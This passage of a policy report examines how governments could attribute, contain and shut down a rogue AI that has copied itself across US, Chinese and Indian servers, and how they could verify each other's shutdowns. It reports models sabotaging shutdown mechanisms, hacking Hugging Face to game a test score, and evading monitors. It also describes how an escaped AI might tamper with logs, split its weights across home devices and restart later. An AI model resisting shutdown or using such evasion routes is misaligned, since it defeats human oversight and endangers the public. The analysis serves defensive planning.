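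Whether anyone ordered a cyberattack can stay unknown for years. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, came to light in 2010, and investigators have strong technical evidence that the United States and Israel made it. Yet Malik and colleagues find no public record of who authorised its use. Someone presumably did order Stuxnet, but after a rogue AI attack, Washington would have to convince Beijing that no order ever existed, which no document can prove.

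The answers also matter in law. A state is responsible for what its armed forces and agencies do, whether a person or a program carries out the act, as Malik and colleagues explain, so a military cyber command could not excuse itself by saying that its AI had misbehaved. If the AI belonged to a private company, an accuser would have to show that the state controlled the particular operation, which the International Court of Justice has made very hard to do. Washington would therefore have good reason to emphasise that the system came from a company, and Beijing to look for military contracts.

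As part of a larger set of interviews for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues asked three specialists whether investigators could recognise a rogue AI by its behaviour. The specialists saw almost no difference, step by step, between an AI acting alone and one that people were directing. Constant activity at inhuman speed would be a poor clue, since an AI could pace itself. They had more confidence in the overall pattern of activity. A rogue AI might do far more than its goal required, or use the skills of a state hacking unit on a trivial target. It also might not buy stolen passwords on criminal markets, where investigators often pick up a trail.

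The attack on Hugging Face, a month after *Signals in the Noise* came out, fits part of this description, since the models did all that hacking to get a better test score. But the evidence is only one case and three people's judgement, and a state could produce the same signs by aiming a capable AI at pointless targets. There is also little data to learn from. One of the specialists said that teams defending company networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this makes no difference to stopping the attack.

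AI also makes it harder to recognise human hackers by their style. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to imitate five hacking groups that work for Russia, China and North Korea. The agents broke into a simulated company network in all ten attempts, and between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used were on the published list for the group they were imitating. They never managed to take over a harder military network, also in ten attempts. Balassone and colleagues conclude that a defender could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. Fooling an intelligence agency would be harder than matching a public list of techniques, because the agency would also look at servers and intercepted messages. Still, a rogue AI that had learned hacking from reports about Russian units might look Russian without intending to deceive anyone.

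### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's exercise on a global cyberattack shows what officials might do before these questions are answered. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials, such as the secretaries of state and defence, who agree on advice for the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and an expert briefed the players. Each run lasted two hours, had two turns and required no preparation.

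In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response although nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

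The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition and hoped China would join it. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the spread.

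Smith and colleagues report that players saw mobilising against China and cooperating with it as mutually exclusive. A president who sends the fleet towards Taiwan cannot easily ask Beijing for help with its data centres later the same day. If the United States mobilised against China over a rogue AI, it would make an enemy of a country whose help it needed, while the AI kept spreading. If it cooperated with China when China had launched the attack, it would be sharing its defensive plans with the attacker.

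The players found it hard to wait for better evidence because they worried about further attacks, and they said that uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems. These measures seem sensible, but some might alarm Beijing. If the American military suddenly tightened its command networks, it could look as though it was preparing to fight.

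All four groups wanted better ways to trace AI agents to their origin or owner, and to tell an accident from an attack. Many players noted that most people with these skills work for AI companies. Players also wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The incident channel that was agreed in September 2026 could partly serve this purpose.

The exercise has limits. The four runs took place over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Only 17 were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts, who made up 11 of the 12 players in one run. The results are themes that RAND staff drew from notes, with no count of how many players favoured each option. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Nobody played China, so whenever players planned to cooperate with Beijing, they assumed it would agree.

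Attribution also mattered so much in the American exercise partly because players were not told who was responsible in the first turn. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a different scenario, in which criminals exploited a government-backed AI model. Players there spent much of their time on when such attacks become a national crisis and how to deal with a developer that their own state had funded. The second turn of the American exercise was unrealistic in a more important way, because players were told that AI agents were responsible, whereas real officials would get an estimate from their intelligence agencies and an assurance from a rival.

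### The alibi problem

A government that launched an attack can also claim that its AI acted alone. Governments have made similar excuses about people. In June 2017, Vladimir Putin denied that the Russian state had hacked foreign elections, but suggested that patriotic Russians might have done it on their own initiative. A runaway AI is a better excuse than a patriotic hacker because nobody can arrest and question it, and because the incidents of 2026 make the story believable.

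Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much a denial backed by evidence should count. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 10% chance that a rogue AI is behind the attack and a 90% chance that the US government is. Washington then hands over server logs that point to a rogue AI. The analysts think there is an 80% chance that such logs would appear if a rogue AI were responsible, since some machines will have lost their records. If the US government were responsible, they think there is a 40% chance that American agencies could forge logs this good.

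Now imagine 100 crises like this one. In 10 of them the AI acted alone, and convincing logs appear in 8. In the other 90 the government is lying, and convincing logs appear in 36. Beijing therefore sees good logs in 44 crises, and the rogue AI account is true in only 8 of them, or 18%. The formula gives the same answer:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 18%

The logs have not persuaded Beijing, because they were only twice as likely to appear if Washington was honest as if it was lying. More logs of the same kind would add little, since an agency that could forge these could probably forge the others too.

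Suppose instead that Chinese and American engineers collect the logs together, directly from the machines, and that this cuts the probability of a successful forgery to 0.04. Convincing logs would then appear in only 3.6 of the 90 dishonest cases, and Beijing's belief would rise to 8 ÷ 11.6, or 69%. Beijing has much better reason to trust these logs, even if they are identical to the ones Washington would have handed over by itself.

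The numbers are invented, and changing them shows what else matters:

| Situation | Starting belief | Chance of good logs if the account is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington hands over the logs | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% |
| A joint team collects them | 10% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 69% |
| A joint team collects them, but the AI often destroys logs | 10% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 53% |
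| A joint team collects them, and Beijing was less suspicious to begin with | 30% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 90% |

An honest government that has no logs to offer, perhaps because a blackout wiped them, is in a worse position than any of these because it will look guilty. In the first situation, if Washington had produced nothing convincing, Beijing's belief that a rogue AI was responsible would have dropped from 10% to about 4%.

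The starting belief matters too, and governments can influence it before a crisis. If Washington had regularly reported smaller AI escapes and those reports had proved true, Chinese analysts would have more reason to start at 30% than at 10%.

Whether 69% is high enough depends on what Beijing is deciding. It would justify isolating the infected servers and delaying retaliation by a day, since both are wise even if the Americans are lying, but not giving American engineers access to Chinese military networks.

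The calculation also overstates the value of joint access because it assumes a false account would require forged logs. A US intelligence agency could deliberately let a real AI system escape near Chinese servers and then hand over genuine records of what the system did. A joint team would find copies of the model and connections between machines, just as it would after an accident. To rule this out, Beijing would need evidence about decisions inside the US government, which would have to come mostly from its own spies.

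### Evidence that governments could share

Technical evidence is still worth sharing because it can establish what the AI did and rule out the simpler lies. Four kinds of evidence seem most useful in the hypothetical case.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What sharing it would reveal | How a rogue AI might tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | When copies arrived, which accounts they used and what they contacted | The layout and weak points of networks, and other customers' activity | Delete or rewrite entries on machines it controls |
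| Fingerprints of model weights | Whether the copies are the company's model | Almost nothing about the model itself | Alter its own weights so that the fingerprint no longer matches |
| Compute records | Who rented chips, when, and how heavily they used them | Customers' identities and the scale of secret projects | Rent under stolen names or break into billing systems |
| Live access for a joint technical team | Whether the other evidence is genuine | Buildings, defences and the investigators' own methods | Behave differently under observation or feed false readings to the team's tools |

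A fingerprint of the model's weights is the easiest evidence to share. A program runs the whole file of weights through a formula to produce a short string of characters, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the model. The company could send the string to Beijing within minutes. Identical files always produce the same string, but changing a single number produces a completely different one, so an AI that adjusted its weights even slightly would no longer match. Engineers could still compare the two sets of weights directly, because a lightly altered copy stays very close to the original. For that, the company would have to show its weights to China, or China would have to hand over the copy it found.

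The main defence against tampering with server logs is to keep copies where the AI cannot reach them. Some companies already send each log entry to separate storage where nobody can change it. Telephone and internet carriers also keep their own records of which machines exchanged data. An AI would have to make consistent changes to the records of several companies in three countries to hide its actions completely. A government that wanted to fabricate the whole account would face the same difficulty, so investigators should check American, Chinese and Indian records against each other even if nobody suspects the AI of tampering.

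Bollinger and colleagues note that many of the most revealing records are closed to outsiders, including the logs that AI companies and cloud providers keep of how customers use their models. A government could order its own companies to produce these records, but would probably want to remove customers' names and any trace of its intelligence agencies before sharing them. Each deletion would give the other side a reason to suspect that something more important is missing. A joint team could avoid this problem by examining the full records on a machine that never leaves the building and taking away only the findings both sides accept.

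Live access to the machines is the most convincing form of evidence and the hardest to arrange. Chinese engineers inside an American data centre would see how the company protects its best models, and American engineers in China would learn which chips Chinese companies had managed to buy despite export controls. Inspectors checking a shutdown would raise some of the same concerns, but investigators need to arrive earlier, while the AI is still running. Because it may interfere with their tools, they would have to bring their own equipment and copy disks with the machines disconnected. Governments would need to choose the team, give it security clearance and agree what it may see before any crisis, because negotiating this from scratch would probably take longer than the emergency.

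In the hypothetical case, some of the best evidence is already in China. If Washington sends the addresses of the infected servers and a fingerprint, Chinese technicians can confirm for themselves that the copies exist and where they came from.

### How Washington checked a Soviet warning in 1977

Something similar happened in August 1977, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Jimmy Carter that South Africa had built a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear-armed state from emerging (National Security Archive, *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977*, 2023). A Soviet satellite had found the site, which included two shafts about 750 feet deep (History News Network, *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*).

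Washington had reasons to suspect propaganda. A UN-backed conference against apartheid was about to open in Lagos, and the Soviet news agency was publicly accusing the United States, Israel and other Western countries of helping South Africa build the bomb (State Department, *South African Nuclear Issue*, 1977). In a draft reply to Brezhnev (Christopher, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, 1977), the United States said it had no evidence of a South African weapons programme and asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout so that American officials could form "an independent judgment". It also complained that the Soviets had issued a press statement along with a private warning.

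American officials could check this claim without trusting the Soviet government. On 13 August, three days after the draft reply, Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, told the acting secretary of state that South Africa had probably built a test site, though the evidence was inconclusive. American photographs showed a tower and other structures needed for a test, and on 15 August Carter told Brezhnev that US reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a news agency story from that month.

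Server addresses could let Beijing check a warning about a rogue AI for itself, as coordinates let Washington check the warning it received in 1977. The 1977 case also suggests that a government should keep accusations out of a warning it wants its rival to take seriously.

In a message in the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked France to join a request to visit the South African site. He suggested adding Canada or the IAEA because neither had a commercial interest that would make the findings suspect. A joint team investigating a rogue AI could likewise include engineers from a country that has no leading AI company and no copies of the AI on its servers. Farley wanted to move fast in case South Africa disguised the site, and an AI can change its records much faster than a government can hide a shaft in the desert.

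The comparison makes the AI case look easier than it is, for two reasons. Shafts and towers are visible from space, and the Soviet Union was reporting another country's test site. A closer match would be a Soviet warning about a Soviet missile that had gone off course, because the government giving the warning would also be the obvious suspect.

The photographs also did not show what South Africa intended. Its government denied on 26 August that the site was for testing explosives and promised that no test would take place. About eight months after the discovery, American intelligence analysts wrote in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain" what the South Africans were doing. The full answer came only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, as Richelson recounts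 in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*.

President Carter did not wait to find out whether South Africa was planning a nuclear test before trying to prevent one. Pierce (2023), in *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew*, quotes a note in which Carter said that prevention was his main aim, and that if the South Africans had to lie about their plans, "Let them save face". If Washington blamed a rogue AI for attacks on China, Beijing could likewise accept that explanation in public while doubting it in private, as long as the attacks stopped and the Americans helped to remove the AI's copies. But a government that had launched the attacks itself would get away with them, and might use the same excuse again.

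## What states could do to stop an AI that has spread

Governments can begin to stop a rogue AI before they agree on who is to blame for it. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026 without knowing whose they were, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching an AI off works if people notice the danger in time, if the dangerous activity runs on machines they can reach, and if stopping it does not create a greater hazard. A single copy on a known server can meet all three conditions. Once copies are running in three countries, some on machines that nobody has found, people can no longer reach them all. Measures drastic enough to reach the hidden machines may create a greater hazard than the AI does.

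Gruetzemacher lists what an AI operating worldwide would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The copies in the invented case still rely on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, so governments can concentrate on data centres, networks and power.

| Countermeasure | What it needs | What it would stop | Harm to people | Whose help it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
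| Close accounts and seize servers | A list of the accounts and machines | The copies on the list | Lost service for other customers on those machines | Hosting companies and their governments |
| Isolate networks | Control of the links into a building or region | Spread, and coordination between copies | Interrupted payments, deliveries and communications | Network operators in each country |
| Power down data centres | Locations, and staff on site | Everything running in the building | Loss of every other service hosted there | Data centre owners and power companies |
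| Withdraw internet routes, names or cables | Simultaneous action by companies in many countries | Much long-distance traffic | Severe economic damage and risks to public safety | Most of the world's backbone networks, for a global shutdown |
| Release specialised AI | A skilled hacking AI that people can still control | Any copies it can find and defeat | Damaged systems, and perhaps a second rogue AI | Every country whose networks it enters |
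| HEMP | Dozens to hundreds of nuclear explosions | Whatever electronics and power grids prove vulnerable | Long blackouts over whole countries | Nobody's to launch, but other nuclear-armed states would have to hold their fire |

### Accounts, networks and data centres

An AI model produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions. If the model writes an instruction to send an email, the program with access to the mail account sends it. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, which people can stop by revoking its passwords and digital keys, closing its account or cutting its connection. "Agent Kill Switch", a product from the software company MuleSoft, blocks an agent's credentials and can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

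Telling the model to stop is much less reliable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

A company can switch off everything it hosts worldwide at once. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company, which could not sort its users by nationality, withdrew the models from everyone. Escaped copies are harder to stop because they run on rented machines under a program that their maker does not control. Only the company that hosts those machines can close the accounts used to rent them, and someone has to tell it which accounts to close.

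AI companies are still working on finding misbehaving agents in their own systems. Under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor watches agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's results, also reported by Axios, are less encouraging, since its monitors missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

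Missing a single server matters because a trained model is small. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second link, which is common in data centres.

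Governments therefore need to act at nearly the same time. If Chinese companies closed the AI's accounts six hours after American companies did, the Chinese copies would have six hours to notice and move. Governments also need to act quickly, because a capable AI that has just escaped has not yet built up spare servers. Gruetzemacher calls this short period the self-exfiltration window. In the invented case, about twenty hours of it have passed by the time Washington's warning reaches Beijing.

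Isolating a network is less precise but doesn't require a complete list of machines. Operators block all traffic in and out of a building, a company or a region, except for connections they have approved. The machines keep running, so investigators can examine their memory. But the copies of the AI keep running too, and one already inside a power company's network could go on doing damage there even after operators had cut every outside link.

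Shutting off a data centre's power stops the copies of the AI running there. Most data centres have batteries and diesel generators, so somebody has to go to the building and switch those off as well as cutting the grid supply. Losing power also clears the memory, which destroys some of the evidence, but the model stays on the disks and can start again when the power returns.

A fast shutdown can also be dangerous. Perez compares it to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut down the parts in a set order. A data centre may run hospital records or the control software for a water system alongside the rogue AI, and engineers would want to move those services first. The AI might use that time to move as well.

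Cutting power to a whole region can endanger the people who live there. When Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, the authorities linked several deaths to the blackout. A deliberate shutdown might have to last much longer. Gruetzemacher warns that even days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages, and recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power in advance. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the public could get through it.

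Future chips might make some of this unnecessary. In 2024 the think tank CNAS proposed chips that run only with a valid, regularly renewed licence, so that an authority could disable them remotely. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against attack, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to ensure that all cutting-edge AI chips included it. Licensing would not affect chips already in use. China would also be reluctant to buy chips that another government could turn off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features.

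### Shutting down the internet

Once the AI is running abroad, all these measures depend on other governments. Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 examines three options that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out at short notice without anyone's agreement: shutting down the internet, releasing specialised AI to counter the rogue one, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). The paper assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the US government.

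Vermeer excludes local steps, such as cutting power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer also excludes bombing power stations and using high-powered microwave weapons, because a first look suggested that both would be hard to do worldwide.

The most direct way to shut down the internet is through its routing system. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the main international networks all withdrew these announcements at once, other networks would lose the routes they use to send traffic, and nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

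Individual governments have cut off their own countries' internet access. In January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to shut down during mass protests, and most of the country's networks disappeared from the global routing system within an hour. They stayed offline for five days.

A global version would be far harder. Vermeer notes that there is no published list of the main international networks, and that most are probably based outside the United States. Automatic monitoring would also detect the sudden change and might reverse it. Attackers could instead forge or revoke the digital certificates used to check routing announcements, but few networks rely on them so far. A very capable AI might build new routes through machines it controls.

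The domain name system (DNS) is easier for Washington to reach. It translates website and other names into numerical addresses. Its top level consists of 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only about a day after a shutdown. The AI could also use numerical addresses directly. "DNS is a solution to a human problem," Vermeer writes, and losing it might cause people much more trouble than it would cause the AI.

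Workers could also disconnect the cables and exchange sites that carry internet traffic. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and more than 600 are in use or planned. On land, networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange sites and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Cutting every connection would be physically impossible in the time available, because large companies have private links and satellites would keep working.

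Cutting the cables would leave only slower connections, which could considerably delay the spread of new copies but do little to stop existing ones from coordinating. Over a satellite link of 100 megabits per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours instead of 13 minutes, but a short instruction from one copy to another would still arrive almost at once.

The shutdown would also hinder the people trying to end the emergency. Banks, traffic control, public safety services and armed forces all use the internet, and engineers in the three countries would lose their easiest way of working together. Vermeer stresses that none of these methods would delete any copies of the AI. People would still have to delete them, and would have to organise that work without the internet.

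### Setting other AI against the rogue system

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that governments might release against a rogue AI. Digital vermin, an idea from the RAND researcher Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Digital vermin and a hunter/killer AI would both need to be good at breaking into computers. The vermin would have to change quickly enough to avoid being wiped out. Ideally they would contain a kill switch for use after the crisis, although the rogue AI might find it and use it first. A hunter/killer AI would have to be strong enough to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control. Vermeer doubts that one system can do both, since the restrictions that keep it controllable might make it lose. The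 hunter/killer AI's main advantage would be legitimate access to entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal or rent its computing power.

A crude version of this idea has been tried. In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was infecting Windows computers around the world, somebody released a second worm, now known as Welchia, that deleted Blaster and installed the missing security update. Welchia was a simple program, and its author wrote it to delete itself the following year, but it created so much traffic searching for new machines that it clogged networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps.

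Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use it later, to remove surviving copies of the rogue AI once other measures had contained them, because specialised AI does not immediately cut the rogue AI off from anything it needs.

In the hypothetical case, sending an American hunter/killer AI into Chinese data centres would be a cyberattack, whatever its target. China could agree to run the American system itself, but its engineers could not reliably check that it would delete only the rogue AI. It would be more acceptable for each country to build its own system and release it within its own networks. The systems would need a way to recognise one another, or they might attack each other.

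### High-altitude nuclear explosions

A nuclear explosion high above the ground sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The electrons curve in the Earth's magnetic field and produce a very short, powerful radio pulse. The pulse creates a voltage in wires and other metal on the ground. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines and can damage the grid.

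Vermeer concentrates on the fast part because it does the most damage to electronics. Its field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. A piece of metal one centimetre long would then pick up:

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts

The energy a wire collects from a nuclear bomb's electromagnetic pulse could permanently damage small components connected to it, and longer wires collect more. A more powerful bomb would not help much, because above a certain size the pulse's peak field barely increases.

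To produce the peak field at ground level, the bomb has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up. The pulse from that height can cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of this area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of it. The number of bombs follows from that figure:

Contiguous United States: 8,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 80 bursts

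A tenth of the world's land: (0.1 × 150,000,000 km²) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 bursts

Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 bursts, using an affected area estimated from a published chart. The tenth of the world's land is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much a government would need to cover. The same calculation for the contiguous United States, China and India together gives about 210. The bursts also could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them.

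Even with enough bombs, the pulse might not destroy the intended machines. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field tenfold (20 decibels), so a centimetre of metal inside would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Many devices also have some protection against voltage surges. Concrete and brick provide less shielding than metal, but still a significant amount. The effect also depends on the length and direction of each wire and on whether the device is switched on. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the effect without setting off a real pulse.

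Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* mentions one well-known example, the Starfish Prime test of July 1962, in which the United States exploded a nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, some streetlights went out and burglar alarms rang, but most of the electricity supply kept working. The test is limited evidence of what a modern attack would do, because the bomb was too high and too far from Hawaii to produce the peak electromagnetic field there, and the electronics of 1962 were generally tougher than today's chips.

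Because of the shielding, the weapon might also harm the public more than the AI. Large data centres are often sturdy and have their own generators, and Barnett points out that some are protected against electromagnetic pulses. Homes, hospitals and water pumps depend on the grid, which Vermeer expects a pulse to disrupt more effectively. If the AI survived on protected hardware, people would have disabled the equipment they needed to fight it.

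Vermeer sets four conditions for using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) against a rogue AI. The pulse must damage enough of the right electronics, the United States must have enough suitable bombs and missiles, the attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts humanity, and other nuclear-armed states must not retaliate against what looks like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially on a global scale. Treaties also ban nuclear explosions in space. If officials knew exactly which data centres to hit, they would need fewer bombs, but they could usually cut the power instead.

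### Whether anything would work by then

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop an AI that has spread worldwide. A country acting alone at short notice would risk enormous damage and probably still fail. Vermeer told Vox that in discussions of these scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

Vermeer's paper is preliminary and covers three options from the point of view of one country. It shows that American officials could not count on any of the three working without foreign help, but not that every possible response would fail. Vermeer considered only options that need no lengthy negotiation, because there would be no time to start one during the crisis. Coordinating in advance would make other measures possible. If governments had already agreed who would isolate which networks and shut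 down which buildings, they could respond locally within hours and leave the internet mostly running. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, also calls for emergency procedures drawn up beforehand.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful about limiting even a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they argue that such a system would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, and that engineers can build defences on those limits. They imagine two people exchanging a message while an AI tries to read it. As the AI improves, the two move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger codes. Finally they use a one-time pad, which no amount of intelligence can break if people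 use it correctly. The paper tapes on the 1963 hotline used the same method.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect protection. Their safeguards would force the AI to use more time and computing power, and would make it easier to catch. The AI might still try to trick or persuade someone into letting it in, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to approve important actions. Countries could apply the same principle to power stations by fitting emergency switches that only a person on site can operate. These measures have to be in place before an AI escapes.

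*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to the RAND work, supports hardening but doubts that it will be easy. Very few security measures have ever had to do as much as these defences would. The paper points out that, if reliable, they would also protect against people who used a superintelligent AI for harm, and would even make it safe to publish such a system.

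At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would have no reliable defence against superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Barnett, who works at the same institute, thinks it would be "almost impossible" to reverse the release of a catastrophically dangerous AI that can run and copy itself without human help, and doubts that an internet shutdown or a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would be enough. Barnett proposes restricting the training of such systems, because governments can find 10,000 chips in one place far more easily than a few chips that could be anywhere in the world.

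Barnett's argument is strongest when the goal is to delete every copy. Vermeer and Heitzenrater focus mainly on protecting important systems, which a government could do even if copies survived elsewhere. Gruetzemacher accepts that copies may survive for a time, as long as they cannot operate freely and people remove them before lifting the restrictions.

Removing an AI that has spread might take a very long time. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among thousands of home devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the weights and restarts the AI. The surest remedy would be to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would go that far.

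If all three countries act within a day or so, they can probably stop an AI like the one in the invented case, which still depends on rented chips and human-run power stations. Neither optimists nor pessimists have direct evidence about whether states could stop a superintelligent AI. The optimists reason from general limits that may be hard to turn into working defences, and the pessimists from abilities that no AI has yet shown.

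### What the United States, China and India could each do

Each of the three governments could deal with the copies on its own territory, and would have less influence over the rest.

| Step | What each country can do at home | What happens if one abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Close accounts and seize servers | Have hosting companies remove the copies they find | Copies in that country keep running and can rent servers elsewhere |
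| Isolate networks | Cut off infected buildings and regions | The others can block that country's traffic, but indirect routes remain |
| Power down data centres | Switch off the buildings it has identified | The others suffer the disruption, and the remaining copies are unaffected |
| Withdraw internet routes | Take its own networks offline | A global shutdown fails if the abstaining country's networks keep carrying traffic |
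| Release specialised AI | Search its own networks | Searching the abstaining country's networks would be a cyberattack |
| HEMP | Damage its own infrastructure, at terrible cost | A burst over the abstaining country would be a nuclear attack |

The United States has the most to contribute. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, according to Barnett, and the company that built the AI can provide the fingerprint that identifies the copies. If the United States did not take part, perhaps because it feared the economic cost, the AI would keep access to most of the computing power it could use, even if China and India acted thoroughly.

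China is well placed to isolate networks. Its international traffic passes through a few state-controlled gateways, and in 2009 the government cut most of the Xinjiang region off from the internet for about ten months. India has often shut down the internet locally, mostly during unrest, but these shutdowns usually affect mobile phones and not data centres.

The United States could shut down some of the copies in India without involving the Indian government, because American companies run large cloud data centres there and could close the rented accounts from their headquarters. This would not work in China, where local partners operate the American companies' cloud services. It would also not stop copies on Indian-owned servers, and the Indian government might resent finding out afterwards.

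A small number of surviving copies can undo much of the work. Suppose that there are 1,000 copies, that 100 of them are in India, and that their number doubles every six hours as long as they can find new servers. If the United States and China delete all of theirs while India does nothing, a tenth of the copies survive. The time before the AI is back to its original size is:

6 hours × log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 20 hours

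If only one copy in a hundred had survived, the copies would take 40 hours to return to their earlier number. These numbers are invented, and a shortage of unprotected servers would slow the growth. But removing 90% of the copies gains less than a day if the other two countries then reconnect to India. To keep the benefit, they would have to stay cut off from India, where many Western banks and airlines have their computer support.

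Other states could not easily force an unwilling government to act either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects to a proposal that rival powers threaten to attack each other's AI projects, because neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If China refused to shut down the copies running in China, the United States could block Chinese internet traffic while it kept trying to persuade the Chinese government, but the block would work only until a copy found a satellite link or a server in another country.

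## Checking that every state has done its part

Suppose China switched off its data centres and the United States secretly left some of its own running. The AI could survive on the American machines, and China would have shut down much of its economy for nothing. Officials in each country would worry about the other doing this before they ordered a shutdown. A government might leave systems on to protect its armed forces or to gain on a rival, but it might also miss a few servers by mistake, and other governments would find it hard to tell which had happened.

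Researchers have mostly studied verification for a different purpose, checking limits on training new models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training above a certain size.

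A shutdown is in one respect simpler to check than a limit on AI training, because inspectors only need to know whether a chip is on, not what it is computing. But a rogue AI can run on far fewer chips than training it would require, so small hidden sites matter much more.

### What governments would have to check

In the hypothetical emergency, each of the three governments would promise to locate the AI chips on its territory, power down the affected data centres, cut their network links and delete every copy of the model.

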